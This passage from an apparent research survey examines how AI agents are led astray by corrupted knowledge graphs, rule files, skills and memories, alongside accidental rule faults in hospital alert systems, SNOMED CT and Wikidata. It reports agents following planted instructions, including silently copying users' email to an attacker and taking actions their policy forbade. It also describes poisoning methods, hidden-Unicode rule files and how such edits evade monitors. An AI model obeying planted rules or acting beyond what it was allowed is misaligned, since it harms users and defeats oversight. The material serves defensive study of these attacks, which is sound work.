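The same problem affects links between entities. Suppose a graph contains "drug X, governed by, guideline A", and its ontology requires every "governed by" link to run from a drug to a guideline. If an attacker changes A to B, the link still meets this requirement, and the agent applies guideline B's limit to every patient who might receive drug X. The guidelines and patient records are unchanged. Checks against the UniProt ontology likewise missed nearly all same-type swaps in queries, because the replacement still had the right type.

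An attacker may be able to change a graph's links without access to the graph. One attack in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) makes small changes to the source text that disrupt *coreference*, the connection between a word such as "it" and the thing it refers to. If a guideline describes drug X and then says to "withhold it below 30", a change to the preceding sentence could cause the graph builder to apply the rule to another drug, with the number and the instruction intact.

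The paper compares the graphs built before and after the attack using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of edges in both graphs by the number in either one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

On LightRAG, the similarity fell as low as 0.0789. If the two graphs had the same number of edges, this would mean only about 15% of the original edges survived. The numbers of entities and edges fell much less, so an administrator who monitored only the graph's size could miss most of the damage. Some of the difference may be natural variation, since a language model doesn't always extract the same relations from the same text. The attack aims to break up the graph and lower accuracy in general, so the similarity score doesn't show how reliably someone could move one chosen rule to another drug.

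### Summaries, edges and scores

Park and colleagues attacked the structures a GraphRAG system builds on top of its extracted facts. They altered community summaries, added edges that lead the search towards unrelated entities, or changed the scores that determine which entities the search returns. They call these structures "schema-level", but none of them is an ontology axiom such as "all mothers are parents". A summary describes what a system found in its documents, and a score ranks an entity for retrieval.

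A false summary can act as a rule. Suppose a graph groups ten drugs that the kidneys clear from the body, and an attacker changes the group's summary to give a limit of 15 for all of them. A global search could return this summary to the model even though the ten entries beneath it are correct. Changing a score makes no statement false, but it might push drug X's guideline so far down the ranking that the agent never reads it.

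The attacker needs write access to the graph after the system has built it, as an insider or through a compromised database connection. Park and colleagues point out that common systems keep summaries in plain files and scores in unprotected caches, without separate checks for tampering. The attacker must also have a representative sample of the questions users ask. The attack uses these questions to find the most influential entities:

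influence(v) = Σ over questions q, Σ over entities s in q, of λ^d(s,v)

Here d(s, v) is the number of links between s and v, and Park and colleagues set λ to 0.5. An entity in a question scores 1 for that question, its neighbours score 1/2, and their neighbours score 1/4. Entities more than four links away score 0.

In the example with ten drugs, suppose each drug links only to a node for the whole group, and users ask one question about each drug. The group node is one link from every drug, so it scores 10 × 1/2 = 5. Each drug scores 1 for its own question and 1/4 for each of the other nine, a total of 3.25. The group node is the better target even though nobody asked about it by name.

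Park and colleagues tested two systems on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives the most effective version of the attack in each case.

| System and questions | What the attack changed | Structures changed | Success rate | Questions affected per change | PoisonedRAG, per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | Edges | 300 of 6,328 | 91.7% | 4.57 | 1.36 |
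| GraphRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Edges | 450 of 9,328 | 88.2% | 3.41 | 1.25 |
| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | Edges | 330 of 440,020 | 88.2% | 5.80 | 0.42 |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Scores | 49 of 311,419 | 94.4% | 6.00 | 0.32 |

The most striking result is in the last row, where 49 changes to a graph with more than 300,000 structures spoiled most of the answers. But those changes were to scores, so the result does not show the effect of a false general statement. Altered summaries, the most rule-like of the three targets, were much less effective than added edges on GraphRAG with HotpotQA (48.5% compared with 91.7%). On HippoRAG 2 with 2WikiMultiHopQA, summaries and edges both reached 88.9%.

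The figures for questions affected per change are hard to interpret. Park and colleagues define them as the number of questions whose answers changed divided by the number of structures altered, and they sampled 1,000 questions from each set. But 330 changes at 5.80 questions each would affect 1,914 questions. The two GraphRAG results also imply more than 1,000, so some questions must have been counted more than once. The last row implies 294 affected questions, which is possible, but then the 94.4% success rate can refer to at most 311 questions, perhaps those the system had answered correctly before the attack.

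The comparison with PoisonedRAG is also uneven. PoisonedRAG builds its false documents for one question at a time, so each change affects few questions, but it doesn't need write access to the graph. Its success rates in the same tests were between 80% and 86%, not far below those of the new attack. An attacker who can only add documents may therefore do nearly as much damage with more effort. The conclusion that changes to shared structures spread further is plausible, but the exact ratios are weak evidence for it.

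Two defences that look for unnatural text missed more than 99% of the changes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are poorly suited to altered scores and edges, which contain little or no text. They propose recording which entries each summary came from and comparing the summary with those entries when the system retrieves it. This kind of check would be easier for scores, which a program can recompute from the graph and compare, than for summaries, because a language model could summarise the same entries in many acceptable ways.

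GRAGPoison, KEPo and ShadowMerge show that a false relation can affect several questions and that agents often follow it. They do not edit ontology axioms, so they do not test what an agent would do if someone changed the definition of a class, moved a class in the hierarchy, or altered which types of entity a relation can join. In a formal ontology, one added class link can create many false memberships, but these attacks do not show how many of those would lead a language model to give wrong answers.

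### Earlier attacks on learned patterns

Researchers were attacking the patterns in knowledge graphs before language-model agents became common. Their targets were *knowledge graph embeddings*, models that represent entities and relations as lists of numbers and use them to predict missing links. TransE, one of the simplest, looks for numbers such that

e(subject) + e(relation) ≈ e(object)

A proposed link is more plausible the closer the two sides are. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, exploited three patterns that such models can learn:

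- **Symmetry:** if x has relation r to y, then y has relation r to x.
- **Inversion:** if x owns y, then y is owned by x.
- **Composition:** if x has relation r₁ to z, and z has relation r₂ to y, then x has relation r to y.

Each pattern is a definite Horn rule. The attacker picks a false "decoy" conclusion and adds the facts the rule needs to derive it, but not the conclusion itself. In the paper's example, a fraud-detection model correctly predicts that Karl is affiliated with a mobster. The attacker adds links that connect Karl to an innocent person, Bob, through a bank account or another person. After training on the altered graph, the model rates the link to Bob as more plausible and no longer predicts Karl's affiliation with the mobster.

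In TransE, two relations compose into a third when e(r₁) + e(r₂) ≈ e(r), so the attacker searches for the pair whose sum is closest to the target relation. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and can only add links near the target, and the model must then be trained on those links. Bhardwaj and colleagues' attacks did better than earlier ones on four embedding models and two standard graphs. Attacks based on symmetry worked in every combination of model and graph, which suggests that the models applied this pattern readily. Symmetry is also the easiest pattern to exploit, since the attacker only has to add the decoy link in reverse.

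This is almost the opposite of the drug X edit, because the attacker leaves a sound pattern unchanged and adds false facts for it to act on. But the difference is less clear in an embedding model, because the model learns its patterns from the same links the attacker can add to.

ROAR, a 2023 attack, brought this approach to graphs of cyber threats. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues consider it the closest predecessor of their work, but note that it manipulates embeddings and makes a model worse at predicting links. An agent that queries a graph directly reads the stored relations, so making embeddings more robust would not protect it. Older embedding methods are still useful to attackers. When ShadowMerge picks a false value, it favours one that nearly satisfies the TransE equation, so the value looks plausible for that entity and relation.

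### False facts in a graph that agents query

By contrast, *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' study of a graph of source code, tests false facts. The main experiment again used the planted function that supposedly cleans user input, and an agent had to say whether the function prevented a common database attack. Each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 30 times after querying the graph through a tool. One of the 270 trials timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269.

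That near-perfect rate came from a yes-or-no question about whether the code was protected. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues instead asked three of the models to analyse the code's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models hedged more when they didn't have to give a verdict. An agent applying a guideline usually has to give one, so the yes-or-no question is closer to the drug X case. The grading also somewhat favoured the attacker. It counted six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as acceptances even though they included caveats, and excluding them would lower the model's rate from 100% to 80%.

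The attacker's skill also mattered. None of three models accepted a function with a suspicious name, and only 15% to 32% of trials succeeded when the name was reasonable but other details were wrong. All three always accepted the function when its name followed the graph's conventions and its description cited a known security standard. The models copied planted examples of obviously insecure code much less often, in at most 20% of trials. Their training let them recognise bad code but not check whether a particular function existed. A hospital's own threshold for drug X would be similarly hard to check.

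In another version, the attacker only changed the properties of a genuine function, marking it as safe and reviewed. The three models tested accepted this in 96.6% to 100% of trials, even when they could see the function's properties before and after the change. They treated the change as a normal update. A history of the graph did expose newly created functions, so keeping old versions helps much more against additions than against edits. If this carries over to rules, an agent shown that a threshold changed from 30 to 15 may conclude that the hospital revised it.

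Telling the model to verify every tool result had no measurable effect. Asking it to review its answer critically made it cast doubt on genuine data exactly as often as on poisoned data, at rates between 73% and 100%. Asking whether an attacker could have planted a particular function worked far better, with detection rates of at least 96.7%, but someone would already have to suspect that function.

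The simplest defence was to give the agents' tools read-only access. In the system studied, agents connected through a shared database session that allowed writing, so anyone with access to that session could change the graph. Removing write permission blocks this route whichever model the agent uses, and causes no false alarms. Attackers could still use other routes, such as the pipeline that loads new data or administrators' accounts. KEPo would still work, because its documents enter through that pipeline. Read-only access would not work for the shared memory that ShadowMerge attacks, since that memory has to store information from users.

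## Rule errors found in working medical and encyclopedic knowledge bases

In the experiments on text and graphs, researchers planted the errors and knew where to look for them. Rules also go wrong by accident in systems people rely on, and these accidents give some idea of how long a bad rule lasts and who notices it. Some of the best records come from hospitals, which used software to apply written rules to patient files long before language models existed.

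### Four faults at one hospital

*Clinical decision support* is software that compares patients' records with rules and shows clinicians an alert when a rule applies. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in this software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the size of each fault by fitting a trend to the alert's daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for weekends, and comparing it with the actual counts during the fault.

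| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule still looked for the old one | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions that could never be met | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Graphs of alert counts |
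| All reminders | A software upgrade introduced a bug | 859,182 extra | A few days | Users complained |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart disease | An outside service stopped listing any drugs in the antiplatelet class | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users complained |

The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so fewer patients than this were affected. Wright and colleagues did not count how many were harmed.

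In the amiodarone case, the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but the unchanged rule still looked for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts still worked. New patients had the new code, but the alert applies only after a year on the drug, so no alerts were missed at first. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the alert when it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the problem the next day.

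The lead-test rule did change. Someone added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status but left the accepted values blank, and the software treated a blank as a condition that nobody meets. The alert stayed off for more than two years, even though Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children and the matching alerts for one-, three- and four-year-olds still worked. Then someone removed the conditions. The hospital's manual change log mentioned neither edit, and a bug made the automatic log useless for reconstructing them, so Wright and colleagues had to restore old backup tapes to find the two conditions. They suspect an engineer opened the wrong rule by mistake. Adding a condition weakens a rule, as the forged exception for drug X does, so a consistency check would not have caught this edit.

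The two faults that produced extra alerts were much easier to notice. After the software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears. Users reported the antiplatelet fault almost immediately, but the hospital took several weeks to trace it to the outside service.

Clinicians notice an alert that shouldn't be there, but they seldom notice when one is missing. They would therefore be unlikely to notice if drug X's threshold were lowered, because that change only removes warnings.

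Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' computer systems. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one such fault. Twenty-four said user reports had revealed faults, but only six said the same of reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The survey shows that the problem extends well beyond one hospital, but it can't show how common the problem is because the officers were volunteers from a mailing list.

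### Wrong numbers, shared definitions and drug classes

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 US healthcare organisations, including some from the Boston hospital. Some of the faults resemble particular kinds of rule corruption. More than half of the rules had been faulty since they went into use.

In a case similar to the drug X edit, an analyst building a chlamydia screening alert typed the wrong minimum age, such as 10 instead of 16. Users reported the error because the alert appeared for girls who were too young. If the analyst had typed 20, the alert would not have appeared for patients aged 16 to 19, and probably nobody would have complained.

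In another case, several rules shared one definition of coronary artery disease. An engineer changed the definition to correct one rule and broke another, without knowing that the second rule used it. An attacker could break rules the same way, by editing a shared definition instead of the rules that depend on it.

Drug classes cause similar problems. *Smashing the strict hierarchy* (Wright, Wright and colleagues) describes three faults involving carvedilol, a beta blocker. Some drug hierarchies allow each drug only one parent class. If such a hierarchy puts carvedilol in a class outside "beta blockers", a rule that checks for beta blockers will miss it, even though the rule and the patient's medication list are both correct. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports nine more faults in rules that depend on how a patient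 takes a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which the drug doesn't reach the whole body.

Among the 68 cases, 33 rules produced alerts for the wrong patients and 18 failed to produce alerts they should have. These numbers probably understate the share of missing alerts, because users had reported 37 of the cases and users report false alerts more readily than missing ones. In 14 other cases, the alert appeared for the right patients but recommended the wrong action or displayed the wrong text, so the number of alerts would look normal.

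### Monitoring how often each rule fires

Hospitals can look for missing alerts by tracking how often each rule produces an alert. One hospital in Wright and colleagues' collection used an outside service to judge whether scans were appropriate. When the connection failed, the alerts dropped from over 1,000 a day to none. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor detected the drop, and the fault lasted only four days.

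Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, reviewed five years of counts for 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon. An expert looked at a graph for each rule and picked out 21 that seemed odd. Further investigation confirmed four faults, none of which staff or users had noticed:

- A warning about enoxaparin, a blood thinner, depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. A new list led clinicians to the real entry instead, and the warnings fell from between 60 and 100 or so a month to fewer than ten.
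- A reminder about flu vaccination had to be switched on each season. In two seasons, the person who normally did this was on leave.
- A reminder to record patients' heights stopped when the hospital retired the software's entry for the clinic concerned.
- An alert about heart disease roughly doubled in frequency after someone edited its list of drugs. The edit should have made the alert less frequent, and the pharmacy staff could not explain the increase.

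Eight of the other odd patterns had legitimate explanations, and nine remained unexplained. Editing a rule in the hospital's software overwrote the old version, which made past changes hard to trace. Even the enoxaparin explanation may be incomplete, because Kassakian and colleagues date the fall in warnings to May 2015 but the new drug list to July.

They also tested a *control chart*, a statistical tool that factories use to spot when a process changes. If a rule fires c times in an average month, and alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, most months should fall within

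c ± 3√c

For a rule that fires 100 times a month, the limits are 70 and 130. Suppose the warning for drug X fires this often. If the forged threshold of 15 removes 60 warnings, the count falls to 40 and the chart flags it in the first month. If the attacker lowers the threshold only to 28 and removes eight warnings, the count falls to 92, well within the limits. Another of the chart's tests flags eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. It could eventually detect this change, but with monthly counts it would need at least eight months of data. An exception for one patient would probably never show up.

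The chart works only for rules with a stable history, which 154 of the 226 rules had. Among these, it flagged 18 of the 19 rules whose patterns the expert had judged odd. Kassakian and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of 95%, but it measures agreement with the expert's visual judgment rather than success at finding faults. The chart also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal to the expert, and nobody investigated whether these were faulty. Three of the 62 flagged rules had confirmed faults.

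More elaborate statistics may help. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on four known malfunctions. All six models detected them, according to the summary in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*. But four known malfunctions are too few to show how the models would perform on unknown ones.

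Many hospitals may lack the means to prevent faulty alerts effectively. Circle Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) summarises a study in which experts agreed on 47 practices for preventing them. The experts acknowledged that limited money and staff make some of these infeasible, and that the most robust methods require a data warehouse, a central store of records built for analysis.

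### Wrong classes in a medical terminology

Decision-support rules often refer to classes of disease or treatment, and many hospitals take these classes from SNOMED CT, an international terminology with about 370,000 concepts. Its "is a" links form a class hierarchy. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) found errors in this hierarchy, including places where it mixed "is a" with other relations, mostly "part of".

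A simplified example shows why this matters. A toe is part of a foot, but suppose a terminology treats it as a kind of foot:

1. Toe ⊑ Foot (every toe is a foot).
2. An amputation of the toe is an amputation whose site is a toe.
3. An amputation of the foot is an amputation whose site is a foot.
4. Therefore every amputation of the toe is an amputation of the foot.

Steps 2 and 3 are correct definitions, and step 4 follows logically. A search for patients who have lost a foot would then include everyone who has lost a toe. The false link is tempting because it correctly classifies a toe injury as a foot injury. The statements don't contradict each other, so a consistency check would pass them.

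Missing links cause errors too. The September 2019 version of SNOMED CT did not classify phlebitis (inflammation) of the anterior tibial vein, in the lower leg, under phlebitis of the tibial vein. A search for the general condition would therefore have missed patients whose records contained only the specific one. Maintainers had added the link by September 2023.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how such errors affect searches of the records of about seven million US patients. If the link from a specific concept c to a general concept p is missing, the share of relevant patients that a search for p still finds, called its *recall*, is

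recall = |N(p)| / |N(c) ∪ N(p)|

Here N(p) is the set of patients returned by a search for p, and N(c) is the set returned by a search for c. If the search for p finds 90 patients and another 10 have only the specific diagnosis, recall is 90%. Searches for every class above p can miss the same patients.

A wrong link from c to p lowers a search's *precision*, the share of its results that are correct. Hao and colleagues calculate this as

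precision = |N(p) − N(c)| / |N(p)|

They apply the formula to p and to every class above it, which probably exaggerates the damage. A disease filed under the wrong heading is still a disease, so a search for patients with any disease should include the patients who have it, but the formula counts them as errors. It also counts as errors patients who have c but belong under p because of another diagnosis.

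Both kinds of error made searches less accurate, by a statistically significant amount. This is not surprising, because removing a correct link can never add relevant patients to a search. The errors' persistence is more telling. Hao and colleagues started with 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in versions of SNOMED CT from 2015 to 2022. By September 2023, maintainers had fixed 368 of them (45%). Of 67 wrong links confirmed in the March 2022 version, 48 were still there 18 months later.

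These counts come from suspicious links that programs found and experts then reviewed, so they don't measure the total number of errors in SNOMED CT. Another audit, *Dissimilarities in the Logical Modeling of Apparently Similar Concepts in SNOMED CT*, examined 60 sets of similarly named medical procedures and found inconsistencies in 30% of them. Some may be harmless, but they make it harder to recognise an odd definition as a sign of tampering.

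### Class errors in Wikidata

Errors can spread further in Wikidata, where anyone can edit a class that millions of others depend on. Wikidata stores declarations that classes are disjoint as ordinary statements and does not enforce them. Doğan and Patel-Schneider, who traced thousands of conflicts to the mistake about genes, counted about 10 million violations in all, most of them individual items that belonged to two disjoint classes. They worked out that they could correct "gene" by removing the links that made it an abstract entity, but postponed the change to avoid interfering with the rest of their study.

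The same two researchers examined a different kind of error in *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024). A *first-order* class has only individuals as members, as "human" should. A *second-order* class has only first-order classes as members, as "watercraft type" should. No class with members can be both, but in June 2024 Wikidata's links implied that nearly 2.4 million classes were. "Human" did not qualify as first-order, partly because several people were listed as instances of themselves.

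A single wrong link can cause many errors. Someone had entered a class called "Ogham Person Concept" as an instance of "human" instead of a subclass of it. This made the class a human being and its members instances of that human being. This error accounted for 538 of the 591 cases in which an item was directly an instance of a person, excluding those caused by loops. In another case, "Bennifer", a nickname for a celebrity couple, was an instance of Jennifer Lopez.

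In July 2024 Patel-Schneider and Doğan edited Wikidata to correct some of these errors. One edit removed a parent from "group or class of chemical entities", which eliminated a source of conflict for more than 3,000 classes beneath it and potentially affected over three million other descendants. But when they ran their queries again, the number of third-order classes that were also second-order had risen from 3,159 to 3,446. Many of the chemical classes were still in conflict through another class, "protein family". Other people had also edited Wikidata in the meantime, so comparing the two counts doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

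Breaking loops worked better. The researchers found 113 items that were wrongly listed as instances of themselves, which disrupted the order of 1,171 classes. Removing these loops and some related errors cut the number of classes that appeared to be of sixth order or higher from 1,413 to 722.

Such errors have been accumulating for years. In early 2016, a study found 15,177 cases in Wikidata where a class was both an instance and a subclass of the same class. A follow-up more than five years later found 2,035,434. Wikidata had also grown a great deal, so its quality did not necessarily fall by the same proportion. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) still calls confusion between classes and instances a fundamental and pervasive problem.

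One reason is that editors often get no warning. Patel-Schneider and Doğan explain that Wikidata never requires editors to confirm an edit that causes a problem, and for many problems it doesn't produce a report afterwards. They attribute this partly to a shortage of tools and partly to community hostility towards anything that makes editing harder. Someone could therefore add a false class link without breaking into anything, and it would be one of many such links. But an error in Wikidata harms an agent only if the agent uses that part of the hierarchy, and these studies don't measure how often that happens.

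### Comparing accidents with attacks

These accidents show that a bad rule can survive for years in a system that professionals use every day. The edit in the lead-test case lasted 850 days even though nobody was trying to hide it. An attacker could choose a change that people are slow to notice, such as a missing warning, a small shift in a threshold or a new code in a drug list. But some accidents are as hard to notice as a deliberate edit would be. The amiodarone fault may be one of them, because it developed slowly and left the rule itself unchanged.

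The known cases are also a biased sample, because researchers can count only the faults that someone found. The typical lifetime of a bad rule could be longer than these cases suggest, or shorter if staff quickly correct most faults and never write about them.

These accidents are a poor guide to how easily an attacker could make such changes, because the people who broke the hospital rules had permission to edit them, or to edit the drug lists and software that the rules relied on. An outsider would first have to get that access, though on Wikidata outsiders can already make most edits. In the hospital cases, a fault in a drug code or an outside classification service had the same effect as a fault in the rule, so an attacker might target those systems too.

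Accidental errors tend to be crude. The lead-test alert stopped completely, so the fault was obvious once somebody graphed the alerts. An attacker usually wants a particular result, and one who wanted to affect a single patient could leave the overall count almost unchanged. An attack on thousands of patients would be harder to hide from a monitor, unless the edit removed some alerts and added a similar number elsewhere.

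The hospital alerts also went to clinicians, who could recognise that a two-month-old boy does not need a mammogram. Users found more than half of the 68 faults in the larger collection. If an agent applied a rule and acted on the result without showing it to anyone, hospitals would lose the user reports that have caught the most errors so far.

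## Altered rule files, skills and memories in deployed agents

The faults in hospital rules and Wikidata were accidents. In agents that people use every day, attackers and advertisers have already tried to plant rules on purpose. Many of these agents carry standing rules from one task to the next:

- A *rule file* is a text file in a software project that tells a coding agent how to work there. The agent loads it at the start of every session, usually under a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.
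- A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one sort of task, such as making slides. The agent always sees the skill's name and a short description, and opens the full instructions when a task seems to call for them.
- *Memory* holds what an agent has saved from earlier work, including users' preferences and lessons it has drawn. Many systems retrieve the entries that most resemble the current task.

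A planted document has to compete with others for retrieval, but a rule file reaches the model every time, and it arrives as guidance to follow. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences which separate instructions from data don't suit skills, because a skill consists of instructions. Users seldom read the skills they install. If a hospital's agent kept drug X's limit in a skill for kidney dosing, changing that limit from 30 to 15 would affect every session in which the agent opened the skill.

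### The Rules File Backdoor

The best-known attack on rule files is a demonstration by Pillar Security, a firm that sells protection for AI systems. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes a rule file that looked harmless to a human reader but contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters, which a model can read. When Pillar's researchers asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page, it added a script from an outside site without mentioning it. They showed the same attack on GitHub Copilot. GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes did not display the hidden characters.

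Cursor replied on 6 March 2025 that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept that position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing what Copilot suggests. On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

Pillar reported no success rate and no victims. *Rules File Backdoor*, a case record in the third-party threat database PromptRiskDB, labels the attack an exercise. GitHub's warning makes the hidden text easier to spot, but it would not flag a bad rule written in visible text.

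The hidden text worked as a rule because it also applied to later coding sessions. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes an attack with a clearer if-then form. Whenever a task needs a certain software package, the rule file makes the agent import the attacker's package instead. The attacker posts the file where developers look for ready-made rule files.

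### Bad guidance in plain sight

Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested something closer to the drug X edit by writing rule files that presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering. The rationale given in the files was that internal code should trust the values it receives, because the component that first admits data is responsible for checking them. Some programs do work this way, so the guidance applies a reasonable rule too broadly. Each file had one version that recommended the practice and another that required it. Neither version contained words like "security" or "attack".

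Three agents completed up to 36 programming tasks with and without these files: Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A completion counted as secure if it compiled and an input known to crash the program no longer did so. With the files, the share of secure completions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, rising in four of the six comparisons. Among 204 pairs of completions, only the one written with the file was secure in 15 pairs, and only the one written without it was secure in another 15.

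The even split suggests that the average effect was small. But each agent tried each task only once, and Santos de Moura and colleagues say that a shift of fewer than six tasks could be chance. For an agent with 36 tasks, six tasks is about 17 percentage points, so a moderate effect on one agent could have gone unnoticed.

Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it told the developer that it had left out certain checks because of instructions in the file. The two OpenCode agents mentioned the file almost only in their reasoning, which was not part of the final message. In 18 sessions, an agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but this did little to protect the code. The code was less secure than the version written without the file in three of these sessions and more secure in two. In one of the three, DeepSeek decided to disregard the file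 but still wrote insecure code.

Legitimate rule files can also have little effect, so developers can't count on agents to obey protective rules, just as attackers can't count on them to obey planted ones. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a 278-word rules file shifted the results of three of four coding agents by less than 2.5 points. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) found that adding security rules made agents warn their users more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks.

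Direct commands have worked better than guidance. In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), commands planted in coding resources succeeded 66.9% to 84.1% of the time in Cursor. Those tests used older models and a different measure of success, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from using commands instead of guidance.

### Malicious skills in public registries

Anyone can publish a skill, and several groups have searched public registries for malicious ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They narrowed these down in steps:

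1. A program searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, and flagged 4,287 skills.
2. They ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Most stole credentials or downloaded harmful code. Only 24 tried to override the agent's instructions, and eight of these also ran code from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues call the other 16 "Agent Hijackers". One email skill they describe contains a corrupted standing rule that makes the agent send the attacker a blind copy of every message, without asking or telling the user.

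In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, another public registry. Of these, 86.3% included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake program first. Twelve (1.7%) targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions, and only one of those was meant to put biased or false content into the agent's answers.

Corrupted rules therefore seem rare among known malicious skills, but the search methods partly explain this. The reviewers in Liu and colleagues' study saw only skills that did something like send out a fake password or contact an undocumented site during a run of up to a minute. A skill that changed drug X's limit to 15 would do neither. Guo and colleagues started from published reports, then looked for more skills by the same accounts. This method favours large campaigns that someone had already noticed, and may partly explain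 their finding that two accounts produced 81% of the skills.

One of Liu and colleagues' cases may be a researcher's demonstration rather than an attack. It is a copy of a legitimate slide-making skill with three added lines that upload the user's files under the pretence of making a backup. The skill's name includes the word "Injected", and the trick closely resembles an example that Schmotz and colleagues use in their tests.

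Other counts vary widely. The security firm Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub in its *Technical Report* (2026), while *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 among about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The totals aren't directly comparable, because Snyk counted copies of a skill separately if they had new names or authors, and did not have time to review everything its detectors flagged. All these studies count published skills, so they give little indication of how many people installed a malicious one or were harmed.

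### Detecting and resisting a planted skill

Guo and colleagues also generated 3,214 malicious skills to test detectors on a wider range of attacks. Two detectors that use language models, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's Skill Scanner, caught 86.6% and 92.7% of all the malicious skills, but only 35.8% and 32.1% of those that put biased or false content into answers. Legitimate skills also tell an agent what to write, so a detector has to judge whether an instruction serves the skill's stated purpose. A third detector, the full version of Sentry's scanner, caught more than 91% of each type but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills.

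*Aletheia* (2026) instead tests whether a coding task needs the permissions that a rule requests. This could expose a rule that uploads files, but a changed threshold would pass because it requests no permissions.

Schmotz and colleagues measured how often agents act on a planted instruction. Some of their instructions are acceptable in one organisation and harmful in another, such as a rule to copy every edited document to an outside server. With no policy on the matter, agents followed these between 41% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash). The researchers then added a policy to the agent's own instructions that either forbade the action or authorised it. This table gives averages for three models:

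| Policy | Planted in the skill's main text | Planted in the short description too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% | 50.1% |

Forbidding the action helped, but the agents still took it about a quarter of the time. They took it less than half the time when it was authorised, so their behaviour only loosely tracked what the organisation allowed. Planting text in the description as well made the attack stronger, perhaps because the agent reads the description before it starts the task. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's text gives an average gain of 10.6 points and its table gives 14.1.

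Language models that screened the skills before use recommended 88% to 99% of the clean ones and rejected most of the poisoned ones. But many of the models also rejected skills with an extra instruction that the policy authorised.

One of the paper's researchers works at Snyk, which sells a skill scanner. Newer models have since replaced those tested. The main results also combine instructions that bias an agent's output with instructions that leak or destroy data, so they are better evidence that agents obey planted procedures than that agents adopt false criteria.

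### Companies that plant preferences

The clearest evidence of people planting rules in ordinary users' assistants comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, the preference can affect later conversations on other subjects.

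Microsoft researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies were real businesses, and some may have used free tools that generate such buttons.

"Trust this site on financial questions" is a rule about which sources to believe, much like a precedence rule. It can distort an answer even if every fact the assistant cites is true, because it changes which facts the assistant looks for. Microsoft also warns that an assistant might extend its trust to comments that strangers leave on the site, which would widen the rule's scope. Some of the prompts instead planted marketing claims about a product, which are closer to false or one-sided facts.

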